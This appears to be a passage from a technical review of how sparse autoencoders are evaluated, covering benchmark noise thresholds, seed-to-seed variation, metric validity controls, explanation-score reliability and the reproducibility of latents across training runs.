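| Sparse probing, k = 1 | 1.2% | 0.009 | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| TPP top-500 | 2.8% | 0.010 | 0.345 | 0.039 |
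| SCR top-10 | 4.4% | 0.008 | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| SCR top-500 | 6.2% | 0.022 | 0.351 | 0.086 |
| TPP top-50 | 23% | 0.021 | 0.094 | 0.083 |

The sae-probes score is steadier partly because it averages over many more tasks than the sparse probing score, so chance variation on any one task matters less. RAVEL's disentangle score is steady because errors in its two components nearly cancel. In the published tables, it equals the average of two other RAVEL scores, one for causing the intended change and one for leaving other attributes alone. Those scores have standard deviations of 0.019 and 0.018, but their errors are in opposite directions.

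Part of the noise in the explanation score comes from choosing 1,000 latents at random. When Chanin kept the same 1,000 latents in every run, s fell from 0.004 to 0.002 on this SAE. On three other SAEs, it fell less or not at all.

### From a standard deviation to a threshold

Suppose a researcher scores SAE A and SAE B once each. Each score is the average the SAE would get over many evaluation seeds, plus noise with standard deviation σ. If they are equally good, the difference between their scores has standard deviation σ√2. A researcher who knew σ would therefore require a difference of at least 2.77σ (1.96 × √2 × σ), which equally good SAEs exceed only 5 percent of the time.

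Nobody knows σ exactly, and five scores estimate it poorly. A 95 percent range for σ runs from about 0.6s to 2.9s. To allow for this, the t multiplier, which is 2.776 for five scores (4 degrees of freedom), replaces 1.96:

smallest reliable difference = t(0.025, 4) × s√2 ≈ 3.93s

This gives the last column of the table. For sae-probes at k = 5, the threshold is 0.008, so a gap of 0.005 between two SAEs is no reason to prefer either. For SCR top-500, it is 0.086, about a quarter of the score. For TPP top-50, it is 0.083 and the score is only 0.094, so one SAE would have to score nearly twice as high as another for a comparison of single evaluations to detect the difference.

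Scoring each SAE with several evaluation seeds and averaging lowers the threshold. For S seeds per SAE, Chanin gives the formula

t(0.025, 2S − 2) × s√(2/S)

The paper's stated results are roughly 1.6s for three seeds and 1.0s for five, but the formula gives 2.27s and 1.46s. Using the multiplier 1.96, as if σ were known, would give 1.6s for three seeds, but the same substitution does not give 1.0s for five. For SCR top-500, the correct thresholds are 0.050 for three seeds and 0.032 for five, instead of 0.035 and 0.022, so a reader who used the stated figures would accept differences that the evidence doesn't support.

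The degrees of freedom in this formula are correct only if s comes from the researcher's own 2S scores. With S = 1 there are zero degrees of freedom, so a researcher who scores each SAE once has to take s from someone else's repeated runs. But s can vary widely between SAEs, depending on the benchmark. In Chanin's tables, which cover four SAEs from three model families, s ranges from 0.005 to 0.009 for SCR top-10, consistent with his description of the noise as varying up to about twofold. For SCR top-500, however, s is 0.007 on an SAE for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.060 on one for GPT-2 small. Those values give thresholds of 0.03 and 0.24, and the second is larger than the GPT-2 SAE's average score of 0.22. When precision matters, Chanin recommends recomputing the threshold for the specific SAE, which takes a few more evaluations and no training.

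Comparing more scores also makes it more likely that some will differ by chance. SAEBench reports SCR and TPP at seven values of N each, and one of the audit's panels includes 34 scores. With a 5 percent threshold for each score, two equally good SAEs will on average show a "reliable" difference on one or two of the 34. A researcher who wants to claim that one SAE is better should name the deciding score before comparing them.

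### Four variants trained from three seeds

A difference above the threshold supports a claim about the two particular SAEs compared, not about the methods used to train them. Chanin trained four variants of one design from three training seeds each to estimate how much the seed adds to the variation in scores.

The design is the Matryoshka SAE. Its loss penalizes reconstruction error for the first few latents alone, then for a larger group that includes them, and so on up to the full dictionary. The variants differ only in how many of these group sizes each training step draws at random, a number n from 1 to 4. All twelve SAEs have 32,768 latents and were trained on 300 million tokens of activations from one layer of Gemma-2-2B. Chanin discarded the earliest checkpoints and kept nine from each run, which makes 4 × 3 × 9 = 108 scores per metric.

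Write x(v, s, t) for the score of variant v from seed s at checkpoint t. The analysis computes three variances:

- V_variant is the variance between the four variants' averages, each taken over seeds and checkpoints.
- V_seed is the variance between the three seeds' averages within a variant, averaged over variants.
- V_checkpoint is the variance between checkpoints within a single run, averaged over runs.

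Dividing each by the sum of the three gives its share. The variant share is the signal that someone comparing designs hopes to see.

Even if all 108 scores were pure noise, the four variants' averages would differ somewhat, so the variant share would be above zero. Chanin simulated 5,000 panels of pure noise to see how large the share gets by chance. It exceeded 0.05 in about 21 percent of them, 0.10 in about 2 percent and 0.20 in less than 0.1 percent. He therefore treats a share above 0.20 as reliable evidence that the variants differ and one between 0.10 and 0.20 as weak evidence. Of the 34 metrics, seven have a share above 0.20 and twelve have one between 0.10 and 0.20.

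The table gives a selection. The last column is the average rank correlation between the orderings of the four variants under different seeds, where 1 means the order is always the same.

| Metric | Variant share | Training-seed share | Checkpoint share | Agreement between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Explained variance | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
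| sae-probes, k = 5 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| RAVEL disentangle | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.49 | 0.20 |
| Explanation score | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| SCR top-20 | 0.15 | 0.68 | 0.17 | −0.33 |
| SCR top-10 | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.46 | −0.20 |
| Sparse probing, k = 1 | 0.05 | 0.71 | 0.24 | −0.33 |

The training seed has little effect on reconstruction here. Its share rounds to 0.00, so it is below 0.005, and the standard deviation between seeds is therefore at most about a ninth of that between variants. This agrees with the small seed spreads that Bistras and Johnson published, and suggests that a single run per variant would have been enough to rank these four variants by explained variance.

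For sparse probing at k = 1, by contrast, the training seed accounts for 71 percent of the variance and the variant for 5 percent, even though repeated evaluation of one SAE changes the score by only about 1 percent. Someone who trained each variant once could find a gap well above the 0.035 threshold and confirm it with more evaluation seeds when the gap was actually due to the training seeds.

The simulated null makes some of these results look better than they are because it contains no training-seed effect. Each variant's average comes from three training runs, so even if the variants were equally good, chance differences between runs would make V_variant about one third of V_seed. For SCR top-20, V_seed is 0.68, so seeds alone would be expected to produce a variant share of about 0.23. The observed share, which puts this metric in the "weak evidence" band, is only 0.15.

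A standard F test makes the same comparison formally. With four variants and three seeds, the differences between variants are significant at the 5 percent level if three times the variant share, divided by the seed share, exceeds about 4.1. This value is about 8 for sae-probes at k = 5 but only 2.9 for RAVEL disentangle, even though RAVEL disentangle is one of the seven metrics above the 0.20 bar. RAVEL's ranking of the variants also barely carries over from one seed to the next, as the last column of the table shows. The cross-entropy and divergence metrics, which measure how well the model predicts after reconstruction, do better on this test than their modest variant shares suggest.

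Chanin also recorded which variant scored best on each seed. On nine of the 34 metrics, the three seeds gave three different winners. If winners were random, the probability of this would be 24/64, or about 0.38, for each metric, so we would expect it on about 13 of the 34, more than the nine observed. Chanin treats this result as an illustration and not as separate evidence. On another nine metrics, the same variant won on every seed, which we would expect on only about two of the 34 if winners were random. Reconstruction measures make up much of this second group.

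The individual shares are imprecise because they come from only three seeds, and they describe one layer of one language model. The checkpoint share also mixes real progress with noise. Mean squared error falls steadily during training, and that fall counts as variation between checkpoints, which lowers the variant share. Comparing the variant share with the seed share directly, as the F test does, avoids most of this problem.

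The small differences between the variants also matter. In a second panel, Chanin trained four much more dissimilar SAEs for 1.5 billion tokens each. The average rank correlation between different metrics' orderings of these SAEs was 0.44, compared with 0.08 for the Matryoshka variants. So the benchmarks can broadly agree when the SAEs are clearly different. But the second panel has only one training seed per SAE, so it can't show how often a retrained SAE would swap ranks with its neighbour.

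### A precise score can measure the wrong thing

Repeating an evaluation shows how much a score varies, but not whether it measures what it is meant to measure. For example, TPP top-500 has evaluation noise of 2.8 percent of the mean on the 65,000-latent SAE, the lowest of any TPP setting. But on all four SAEs in the second panel, the score fell as training continued, by between 0.026 and 0.062 per billion tokens. Over the 1.4 billion tokens after the initial warm-up, the steepest decline amounts to about 0.09, more than twice the threshold of 0.039. A careful researcher who compared an early checkpoint with the final one would conclude, with a narrow interval, that training had made the SAE worse.

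SCR top-500 also fell during training. At the usual setting of N = 10, SCR fell for two of the four SAEs. Over the same period, reconstruction, probing and explanation scores all improved.

Chanin tested whether training really does spoil some property that SCR and TPP detect, using an artificial model built from 16,384 known directions. He trained 35 SAEs on the model's activations and compared their benchmark scores with how closely their dictionaries matched the true directions. SCR top-500 had a rank correlation of −0.64 with this match, so better dictionaries tended to score lower. SCR top-10 had a correlation of +0.65, but a perfect SAE, built directly from the true directions, scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones.

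TPP's correlation with the match was about zero at N = 10 and +0.60 at N = 500. But in a control using features that the SAEs had no room to learn, the N = 500 correlation was even higher, at +0.71. TPP top-500 therefore doesn't specifically measure whether an SAE has learned the features in the test.

Sparse probing does better on this test, with correlations between +0.48 and +0.87 in most of the comparisons, but its scores can reach a ceiling. At k = 16, nearly every trained SAE exceeded 99 percent accuracy on single features, while the match between their dictionaries and the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. An interval around such a score would be very narrow, mainly because scores this close to 100 percent have little room to vary.

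In a cruder control, Chanin shuffled the decoder directions of a smaller Gemma Scope SAE, so each latent fired as before but added the wrong direction to the reconstruction. The explanation score stayed at 0.790 and the sae-probes score at 0.881, but RAVEL disentangle dropped from 0.697 to 0.290. Explanation and probing scores therefore depend on when latents fire, and they would not reveal that an SAE's decoder directions were useless.

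He also replaced the SAE's weights with random ones and adjusted the firing threshold to keep about the same number of latents active. The sae-probes score was still 0.745, and the explanation score was 0.694. Compared with a floor of 0.5 or zero, these scores would make the random SAE look weak but meaningful. Without a null baseline measured this way, an interval around a benchmark score can't show how much an SAE learned.

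### Explanation scores for models that have learned nothing

Randomising the SAE does not show how much of the score depends on the underlying language model. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on normal Pythia language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on randomised copies. One kind of copy used the weights from before training. Others had new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, and some of these kept the original token embeddings (the vectors that represent each token at the input).

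Heap and colleagues then scored explanations of 100 latents per SAE by "fuzzing", in which a judge model reads an explanation and a text with certain tokens marked, and decides whether the marked tokens fit the explanation. For the largest model, the scores from the trained and randomised versions overlapped across layers. The gap was wider for the smallest models, and Heap and colleagues note that Bricken and colleagues had earlier found a clear separation in one-layer transformers. So whether explanation scores can distinguish a trained model from a randomised one depends on the model.

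A second control helps explain the overlap. In the trained model, Heap and colleagues replaced every token's embedding with fresh random noise, so the same word no longer had a consistent representation. Scores fell to about chance. A randomised transformer, by contrast, still carries information about which token it has received, so an SAE can find latents that fire on that token alone, for which "fires on this word" is an easy and correct explanation.

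The measurements fit this account. Latents from randomised models tended to fire on one or a few distinct tokens. In the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as expected if they represented more abstract properties. The explanation score doesn't distinguish a latent for a word from a latent for an idea if the judge can predict when each fires. A high score is therefore good evidence that a latent fires in a describable pattern, but poor evidence that the pattern results from anything the language model learned.

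Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the comparison with GPT-2 and found that SAEs on a randomly initialised copy could still score highly on detection, in which the judge classifies whole texts by whether they activate a latent. Their stability measure distinguished the two models, because the share of stable latents collapsed for the random copy over a wide range of matching thresholds. That measure needs several training seeds, but a randomised model can serve as a baseline for explanation scores even with only one seed.

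### How the scoring pipeline moves explanation scores

Producing an explanation score requires many decisions unrelated to the SAE. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied four of them: the body of text (four kinds, from general web pages to code), the random draw of example texts for each latent (five), the model that writes the explanation (two) and the wording of the explanation (the original and three paraphrases). They tested SAEs on Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, a Swiss multilingual model.

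They scored explanations on detection, fuzzing, simulation and purity. In simulation, the judge predicts how strongly a latent fires, and the score is the correlation between those predictions and the latent's real activity. Purity measures whether the texts that activate a latent most strongly are the ones that express the described concept.

They measure reliability with the intraclass correlation, which is the variance between latents divided by the sum of that variance and the variance within each latent across conditions. A value of 1 means that each latent gets the same score under every pipeline. They consider values below 0.5 poor. The table gives their results for Pythia-160M.

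| What changes | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body of text | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Draw of examples | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 | −0.01 |
| Explaining model | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Wording | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.65 |

Some of the low reliability across bodies of text is expected, since a latent for Python code should look different on Wikipedia. This doesn't explain the variation between draws of examples, because each draw picked ten texts from the same corpus, out of the 100 that activate the latent most. For one latent, the five draws led to nearly identical explanations, but its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that the texts used for scoring cause the instability and that checking whether explanations agree won't detect it.

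Across the five draws, the published average simulation scores on Pythia-160M were 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12. With about 239 latents and the reported standard deviations, a 95 percent interval over latents has a half-width between 0.03 and 0.04 in most of these draws. A researcher who used only the third draw would report 0.52 ± 0.03, while one who used only the fifth would report −0.12 ± 0.03. Adding latents would narrow both intervals but would not bring them closer together, because the draw shifts the average of all latents at once.

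Detection's mean varied much less, from 0.611 to 0.629 over the same draws, so this result doesn't contradict the small evaluation noise that Chanin found for SAEBench's explanation score. That score averages 1,000 latents under one fixed pipeline, so errors in individual latents largely cancel. Those errors matter when someone uses the scores to select latents. For simulation, detection and purity, the ten best latents under one draw overlapped with the ten best under another about as much as two random selections would. Paraphrasing the explanations barely changed the simulation and detection rankings, with overlaps more than 40 times the chance level on Apertus-8B.

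Van der Ben and colleagues also compared three SAE designs. In seven of the eight combinations of model and score, the design accounts for 3 percent or less of the variance that they attribute to the design and the four pipeline choices together. The exception is detection on Apertus-8B, for which their table gives 15 percent and their text gives 11 percent. They trained or downloaded only one SAE of each design, so these shares include any effect of the training seed.

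This comparison is more relevant to scores from separate papers than to scores from a single study. The share for the body of text is large partly because the texts compared were as different as encyclopedia articles and code, whereas two SAEs in the same study would normally be scored on the same text. Within one study, much of the pipeline's effect is common to both SAEs and drops out of the difference. A gap between scores from separate papers could easily come from differences in the pipelines alone.

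Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the evaluation with several draws and reporting either the intraclass correlation or how far the overlap between the top latents exceeds chance. They suggest that the correlation should be at least 0.5 and the overlap at least twice the chance level. Their five-draw experiment on Pythia-160M took six hours and about 6,000 calls to a language model, with no further SAE training.

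## The same autoencoder trained again with another seed

Retraining an SAE with a new seed barely changes its explained variance, but it can change some benchmark scores considerably. Researchers can't tell from either result whether the new SAE contains the same latents. For most uses of SAEs this matters more, because people name individual latents, switch them off and use them in explanations.

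In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on the output of one block of Pythia-160M. Both were trained on the same eight billion tokens in the same order, and only their random starting weights differed. Rerunning the training would usually change the order of the data too, so two ordinary runs may differ somewhat more than these did.

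### Matching the latents of two runs

An SAE's latents have no inherent order, since reordering its encoder rows and decoder columns in the same way doesn't change its output. Comparing latent 500 of one run with latent 500 of another is therefore meaningless, so Paulo and Belrose use the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity.

Repeatedly taking the best remaining pair doesn't always find the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine. Suppose latent A1 has a cosine of 0.9 with B1 and 0.8 with B2, while A2 has 0.8 with B1 and 0.1 with B2. Pairing A1 with B1 first leaves A2 with B2, for an average of 0.5, but swapping the partners gives an average of 0.8. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing without trying them all. It takes very little compute compared with training. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, matching two SAEs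 of 6,144 latents took under two seconds on an Apple M4 chip.

Paulo and Belrose run the matching algorithm twice, once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions. They call a latent "shared" if it gets the same partner both times and both cosines are at least 0.7, and an "orphan" otherwise. The encoder condition matters because two latents can add the same direction to the reconstruction while firing on different tokens. Pairs on which the encoder and decoder matchings agree have an average cosine of 0.72, compared with 0.33 for the others.

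Some studies skip the one-to-one pairing and match each latent to its nearest neighbour in the other SAE, even if several latents share the same match. Gerasimov and colleagues tried both methods and got almost identical sets of matched latents.

### How many latents come back

The two SAEs shared only 42 percent of their latents. Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more and found that about 35 percent of an SAE's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

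These figures show that some latents return in nearly every run and others hardly ever. If every latent had the same independent 42 percent chance of returning in each new run, only about 1 percent (0.58⁸) would be missing from all eight. The share found in only one SAE fell slowly as Paulo and Belrose added seeds, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the decline better than one that approaches zero. On a larger model, Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with about 131,000 latents each shared only 30 percent of them.

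Gerasimov and colleagues measured reproducibility latent by latent. They trained 96 SAEs on the activations of one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, of which 64 are active per token. They again changed only the starting weights. For each latent i in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contain a decoder direction with a cosine of at least 0.7 to it. If that count is Xᵢ, the estimated reappearance probability is

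p̂ᵢ = Xᵢ / 95

With 95 comparisons, the standard error of the estimate p̂ is at most about 0.05. A researcher with only one extra run would get just a yes or a no for each latent. Gerasimov and colleagues call a latent stable if p̂ is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. In this setting, 52 percent of latents were stable and 10 percent were unstable.

The average reappearance probability was about 0.75, so two of these SAEs would share about three quarters of their latents on average. This is much higher than 42 percent, but the studies used different models, different sites within them and different dictionary sizes, and Gerasimov and colleagues require only the decoder directions to match. The matching rule can change the share greatly, so a published share means little unless the paper also states the rule. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders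 with Weight Regularization*, trained SAEs on images of handwritten digits with common default settings. In these SAEs, 48 percent of latents had a counterpart by decoder cosine, but fewer than 2 percent met the strict rule of Paulo and Belrose.

### What raises and lowers the share

Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained with different seeds share a smaller fraction of their latents when the dictionary is wider or more latents are active per token, and a larger fraction when training is longer. ReLU SAEs with a penalty on h overlapped more than SAEs that keep only the k largest entries (TopK SAEs). This helps explain why earlier studies of GPT-2, which used ReLU SAEs with smaller dictionaries, reported overlaps above 90 percent.

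Gerasimov and colleagues report figures for the autoencoder's design and its number of active latents, all from autoencoders with 16,384 latents trained on GPT-2. JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned firing threshold.

| Design | Active latents per token | Explained variance | Unstable latents | Stable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
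| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

The ReLU SAE is by far the most reproducible, but it also has the worst reconstruction. The last two rows have the same explained variance, yet the JumpReLU SAE has only a third as many unstable latents, so a simple trade-off between reproducibility and reconstruction doesn't explain the whole table. As training increased from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable latents in the TopK SAE fell at first and then levelled off at about 8 percent.

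Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) reach the opposite ranking in *Position*. They trained several designs on Pythia-160M and found TopK SAEs among the most consistent, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.80 between matched latents. They suggest that their ReLU SAEs probably scored low partly because many of the latents almost never fire, and these rarely match anything. They also tuned each design to maximize its consistency, whereas Gerasimov and colleagues compared designs at similar numbers of active latents. The ranking depends on the tuning and on how the score treats latents that hardly fire, so someone with a single SAE has reason to be wary of assuming that its design makes it reproducible.

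### What the missing latents are like

Unstable latents tend to fire less often than stable ones. In the GPT-2 experiment, they were active on 0.18 percent of tokens on average, compared with 0.44 percent for stable latents. But Paulo and Belrose also found many orphans that fire more often than latents present in all nine of their SAEs.

To measure each kind's contribution, Gerasimov and colleagues switched off either N randomly chosen stable latents or 4N unstable ones. The factor of four more than compensates for the unstable latents' lower frequency, because four times 0.18 percent is 0.72 percent. Even so, removing the unstable latents lowered explained variance only slightly and raised the model's next-token loss modestly, while removing the stable ones did much more damage.

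Stable and unstable latents also respond to different kinds of text. An explanation pipeline used the word "substring" to describe 39 percent of unstable latents and 11 percent of stable ones. It used "phrase" to describe 4 percent of unstable latents and 32 percent of stable ones. A typical unstable latent fires on words that begin with "Tro", and a typical stable one fires on "no longer" and similar negations.

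Orphans can still be interpretable, so it would be wrong to dismiss them as noise. One orphan in Paulo and Belrose's first SAE fires on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. A judge model could predict its activity from that description with a score of 0.87, although its cosine similarity with its matched partner in the second SAE was only 0.10. Latents found in more SAEs scored higher on average, but many found in only one were also easy to describe. A single run therefore misses patterns that a person would recognise as meaningful.

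In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (ICLR 2026), Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way of dividing up the activations, not a complete list of the features the model "truly" uses. On this view, there is no single correct dictionary, just as there is no single correct way to divide a map into regions. The easily described orphans support this view, but it doesn't by itself explain why half of the latents in the GPT-2 experiment reappear in at least 95 percent of runs. Something in the activations must favour those directions.

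### A fixed plane without fixed directions

Gerasimov and colleagues propose a more specific explanation for why some latents don't reappear. Two SAEs may learn the same subspace of activation space and differ only in the directions they use as its basis.

An invented example in two dimensions shows how this can happen. Suppose part of the activation lies in a plane, with points spread evenly in all directions around the origin. An SAE has three latents to spend on this plane. Because latents can only add their directions and never subtract them, it needs directions that surround the origin, and three at 0, 120 and 240 degrees will do. Every point in the plane is then a sum of at most two of them. A second SAE learns 60, 180 and 300 degrees, which works equally well. The point at distance 1 and angle 30 degrees, for example, is

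- 1.155 times the 0-degree direction plus 0.577 times the 120-degree direction in the first SAE;
- 1.155 times the 60-degree direction plus 0.577 times the 300-degree direction in the second.

Both reconstructions are exact, both use two latents, and the penalty on h is identical. In fact, turning all three directions by any angle leaves the average loss unchanged, so the loss can't determine the angle and the seed does. Yet the closest directions in the two SAEs are 60 degrees apart and have a cosine of 0.5. By the 0.7 rule, all six latents are orphans, even though the SAEs agree completely about the plane. (A turn of less than 45 degrees would have passed the rule.)

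If the points had instead clustered along three particular directions, the loss would have favoured those directions and every seed would probably have found them. Evenly spread data is an extreme case, but Gerasimov and colleagues show that the problem also arises when true directions exist. They built artificial 32-dimensional activations from 100 known directions, of which 80 could point anywhere and 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly with every seed. The latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, even though those directions were equally real. The model may therefore have a definite feature even where a latent fails to reappear.

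The evidence from GPT-2 is less direct. Gerasimov and colleagues found the subspace that best fits the unstable latents of one SAE, then checked how well it fits the unstable latents of the other SAEs. It fit almost as well as the best subspace for each of those SAEs. But by their measure, the unstable latents fill about 60 to 65 percent of the available dimensions, compared with about 80 percent for stable ones, so a shared subspace still leaves a lot undetermined about the individual latents. They caution that their results don't prove that every unstable latent in a real model comes from a choice of basis.

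If this account is right, someone with one SAE can more safely claim that "the model represents something in this plane" than that "the model has a feature at 0 degrees", because the first claim could hold in every run and the second would be true of only one dictionary.

### Training for consistency

Song and colleagues see the instability as a defect that better methods can reduce, and they want researchers to report consistency alongside reconstruction. They argue that unstable latents waste effort, because people have to interpret each new dictionary from scratch, and that circuits built from such latents are hard to verify.

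A theorem about sparse codes offers some support for the hope that training with another seed gives the same dictionary. Suppose two dictionaries both reproduce the data exactly with k active latents per example, and within each dictionary, different codes with k active latents always produce different outputs. If the data are rich enough, the dictionaries must be identical apart from the order and scaling of their directions. These conditions are far from practice. The theorem gives its guarantee for a data set of k × C² examples, where C is the number of ways to choose k latents from the dictionary. For 16,384 latents with 64 active, that is roughly 10³⁶³ examples. The corresponding SAE on GPT-2 also leaves about a tenth of the variance unexplained, so it doesn't meet the condition of exact reconstruction. The theorem shows that sparse data can determine a dictionary, but it doesn't guarantee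 that any particular SAE would come out the same with another seed.

Their artificial data also show that an SAE can recover the true directions accurately without being consistent across seeds. An SAE with 160 latents, trained on data built from 80 true directions, matched those directions with an average cosine of 0.95, but two such SAEs matched each other at only 0.77. Because there were more latents than directions, each run could represent the same direction in several acceptable ways, and different runs learned different ones.

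Several groups have tried changing the training. Jedryszek and Crook added a small penalty on the squared size of the SAE's weights. On Pythia-70M, the fraction of working latents shared across three seeds rose from under 2 percent to about 35 percent, and adding a latent's direction to the model's activations was about twice as likely to shift the model's text towards the expected concept. But the penalty also shrank about 90 percent of the latents to nothing. With 40 latents active per token, the number still working fell from 16,384 to 1,699, so the number of shared latents rose only from at most 330 to about 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that most of the benefit comes from the smaller dictionary, but they haven't yet compared their SAE with one that had about 1,700 latents from the start.

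Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, changed how the latents get their values. A standard encoder computes all of them in one quick step, which may be a poor choice for the current dictionary, and the dictionary then learns from these poor values. Their method, ConSDL, drops the encoder and works as follows:

1. For each activation, search for the nonnegative values that minimize the squared error plus a penalty on their sum.
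2. Keep the latents that this search selected and readjust their values without the penalty, which had made them too small.
3. Update the dictionary to reduce the error, with an extra penalty when two latents that fire together point in nearly the same direction.

Across 36 combinations of model, dictionary size and sparsity, the cosine between matched directions averaged 0.84. This is 17.6 percent above the average of six existing designs but only 1.9 percent above the best of them. The correlation between the values of matched latents improved more, by 35.9 percent over the average and 13.3 percent over the best. The search makes training require more computation, and Choi and colleagues tested only small models.

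They also found that near-duplicate directions can inflate consistency scores. Without the extra penalty in step 3, the average cosine on one vision model rose from 0.78 to 0.85, but 5,564 of the 12,288 directions were near-copies of others, which makes matches easier to find. Starting from the same seed can also make SAEs more similar. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in the Gemma Scope collection started from the same random seed, so similarities between its SAEs on neighbouring layers may come partly from that choice.

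Another approach is to train many SAEs and keep the directions they share. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the distinct directions from several runs, initialized a new SAE with those that reappeared most often, and trained it briefly. It had far fewer unstable latents and almost the same explained variance. This doesn't help a group that can do only one run, unless someone else has published SAEs from other runs.

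None of these methods removes the instability on real activations, so each new recipe still needs at least one retraining to measure its consistency. The improvements suggest that the instability doesn't come only from the language models, since changing the training method can greatly change the share of features that recur across seeds.

### Switching off a latent and its match

Researchers often use latents to intervene on a model, for example by removing one latent's contribution and running the later layers on what remains. A matching latent from another seed should then have the same effect, which a similar direction doesn't guarantee. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* tests whether matched latents have the same effect in DINOv2 and SigLIP, two models that turn images into vectors.

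The study trained five SAEs in each of three settings. It sampled 128 latents from each SAE and paired each one with its match in each of the other four, giving 2,560 pairs per setting. For each pair, it removed the sampled latent and its match separately and recorded how each removal changed the model's output. The error is the squared distance between the two changes divided by the squared size of the sampled latent's change. A pair passes if the error is at most 0.25, which is the error for a match that has the right effect at half the strength.

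| Setting | Pairs with both cosines above 0.7 | Pairs that pass | Latents that pass in all four other SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 20% | 12% | 8% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 52% | 41% | 33% |
| DINOv2, layer 11, half as many latents | 79% | 70% | 58% |

Chance does not explain these passes. In the comparison with an SAE whose decoder directions stayed random, none of the 9,600 pairs passed, and shuffling the matches also produced no passes. But at layer 6 of DINOv2, about 40 percent of the pairs with both cosines above 0.7 failed.

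A formula in the study helps explain why the 0.7 rule is too lenient here. Let c be the cosine of the two decoder directions, ρ the cosine between the two latents' values across the tokens, and r the ratio of their overall strengths. At the layer where the removal takes place, the error is

1 + r² − 2rcρ

If the two latents fire on the same tokens with the same strength, r and ρ are both 1 and the error is 2(1 − c). At c = 0.7 the error is 0.6, more than twice the limit, and the pair would pass only if c reached 0.875. Any difference in when the latents fire raises the required c further. This error takes a fraction of the full test's time to compute, and it correctly predicted whether a pair would pass that test for about 99 percent of pairs.

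The study also tested whether a combination of latents could replace a poorly matched one, as the choice-of-basis account might suggest, by fitting a weighted sum of all the second SAE's latents to that latent's contribution. Among the hundreds of pairs in each setting that failed the 0.7 rule, at most 11 passed with the weighted sum. Sharing a subspace is apparently not enough, because a latent's effect also depends on when it fires, and a fixed mixture of other latents generally won't fire in the same pattern. Both models process images, and at layer 6 more than 500 latents were active at once, so the percentages may not carry over to SAEs on language models.

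The 95 percent interval around the 12 percent figure for layer 6 is 9.6 to 14.2 percent, but it comes from resampling latents while keeping the five trained SAEs fixed.

### What one dictionary can show

When a researcher finds a latent in a single run, its existence, its firing pattern and the effect of removing it are facts about that run's dictionary. The researcher can't conclude from one run that the language model itself has a separate feature with the same boundaries.

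Failing to find a latent is much weaker evidence than finding one. Suppose that half of all SAE runs would learn a latent for some property if the model represents it, and none would if the model doesn't. A researcher who initially considers the two possibilities equally likely, and finds no such latent in one run, should still give a 33 percent chance that the model represents the property. Five independent runs without the latent would lower that to 3 percent.

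The published reappearance rates make single runs look more complete than they are, because they describe only latents that turned up in some run. In another hypothetical case, 100 features appear in every dictionary and 100 others each appear in one dictionary out of ten. A typical dictionary then contains 110 of the 200 features. Those 110 have an average reappearance probability of 0.92, but the dictionary is missing 45 percent of the features SAEs can find.

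Rare properties are the easiest to miss. In Song and colleagues' TopK SAEs, latents that fired fewer than about 2.4 times per million tokens had an average cosine of 0.51 with their matches, compared with 0.96 for the most frequent ones. If lying is rare in the training text, the lack of a latent for it in a dictionary is weak evidence that the model has no such feature. This is a problem for some researchers' hope of verifying that a model will never lie by listing all its features.

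## Similarity between two dictionaries, with an interval

The share of latents that two SAEs have in common depends on a similarity cut-off, such as 0.7. Many papers avoid the cut-off by averaging similarity over all latents. That average is hard to interpret alone because two unrelated dictionaries don't score zero. The easiest intervals to compute for it either ignore variation between training seeds or are shifted away from the correct value.

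### Decoder scores and activation scores

Let aᵢ and bⱼ be the decoder directions of two SAEs, scaled to length 1, with m latents in each. The simplest score gives every latent its closest counterpart:

mean maximum cosine = (1/m) Σᵢ maxⱼ |aᵢ · bⱼ|

Several latents of one SAE can claim the same partner, and the score can change when the two SAEs swap places, so Jedryszek and Crook average both directions. The mean matched cosine forbids sharing:

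mean matched cosine = (1/m) max over π of Σᵢ |aᵢ · b_π(i)|

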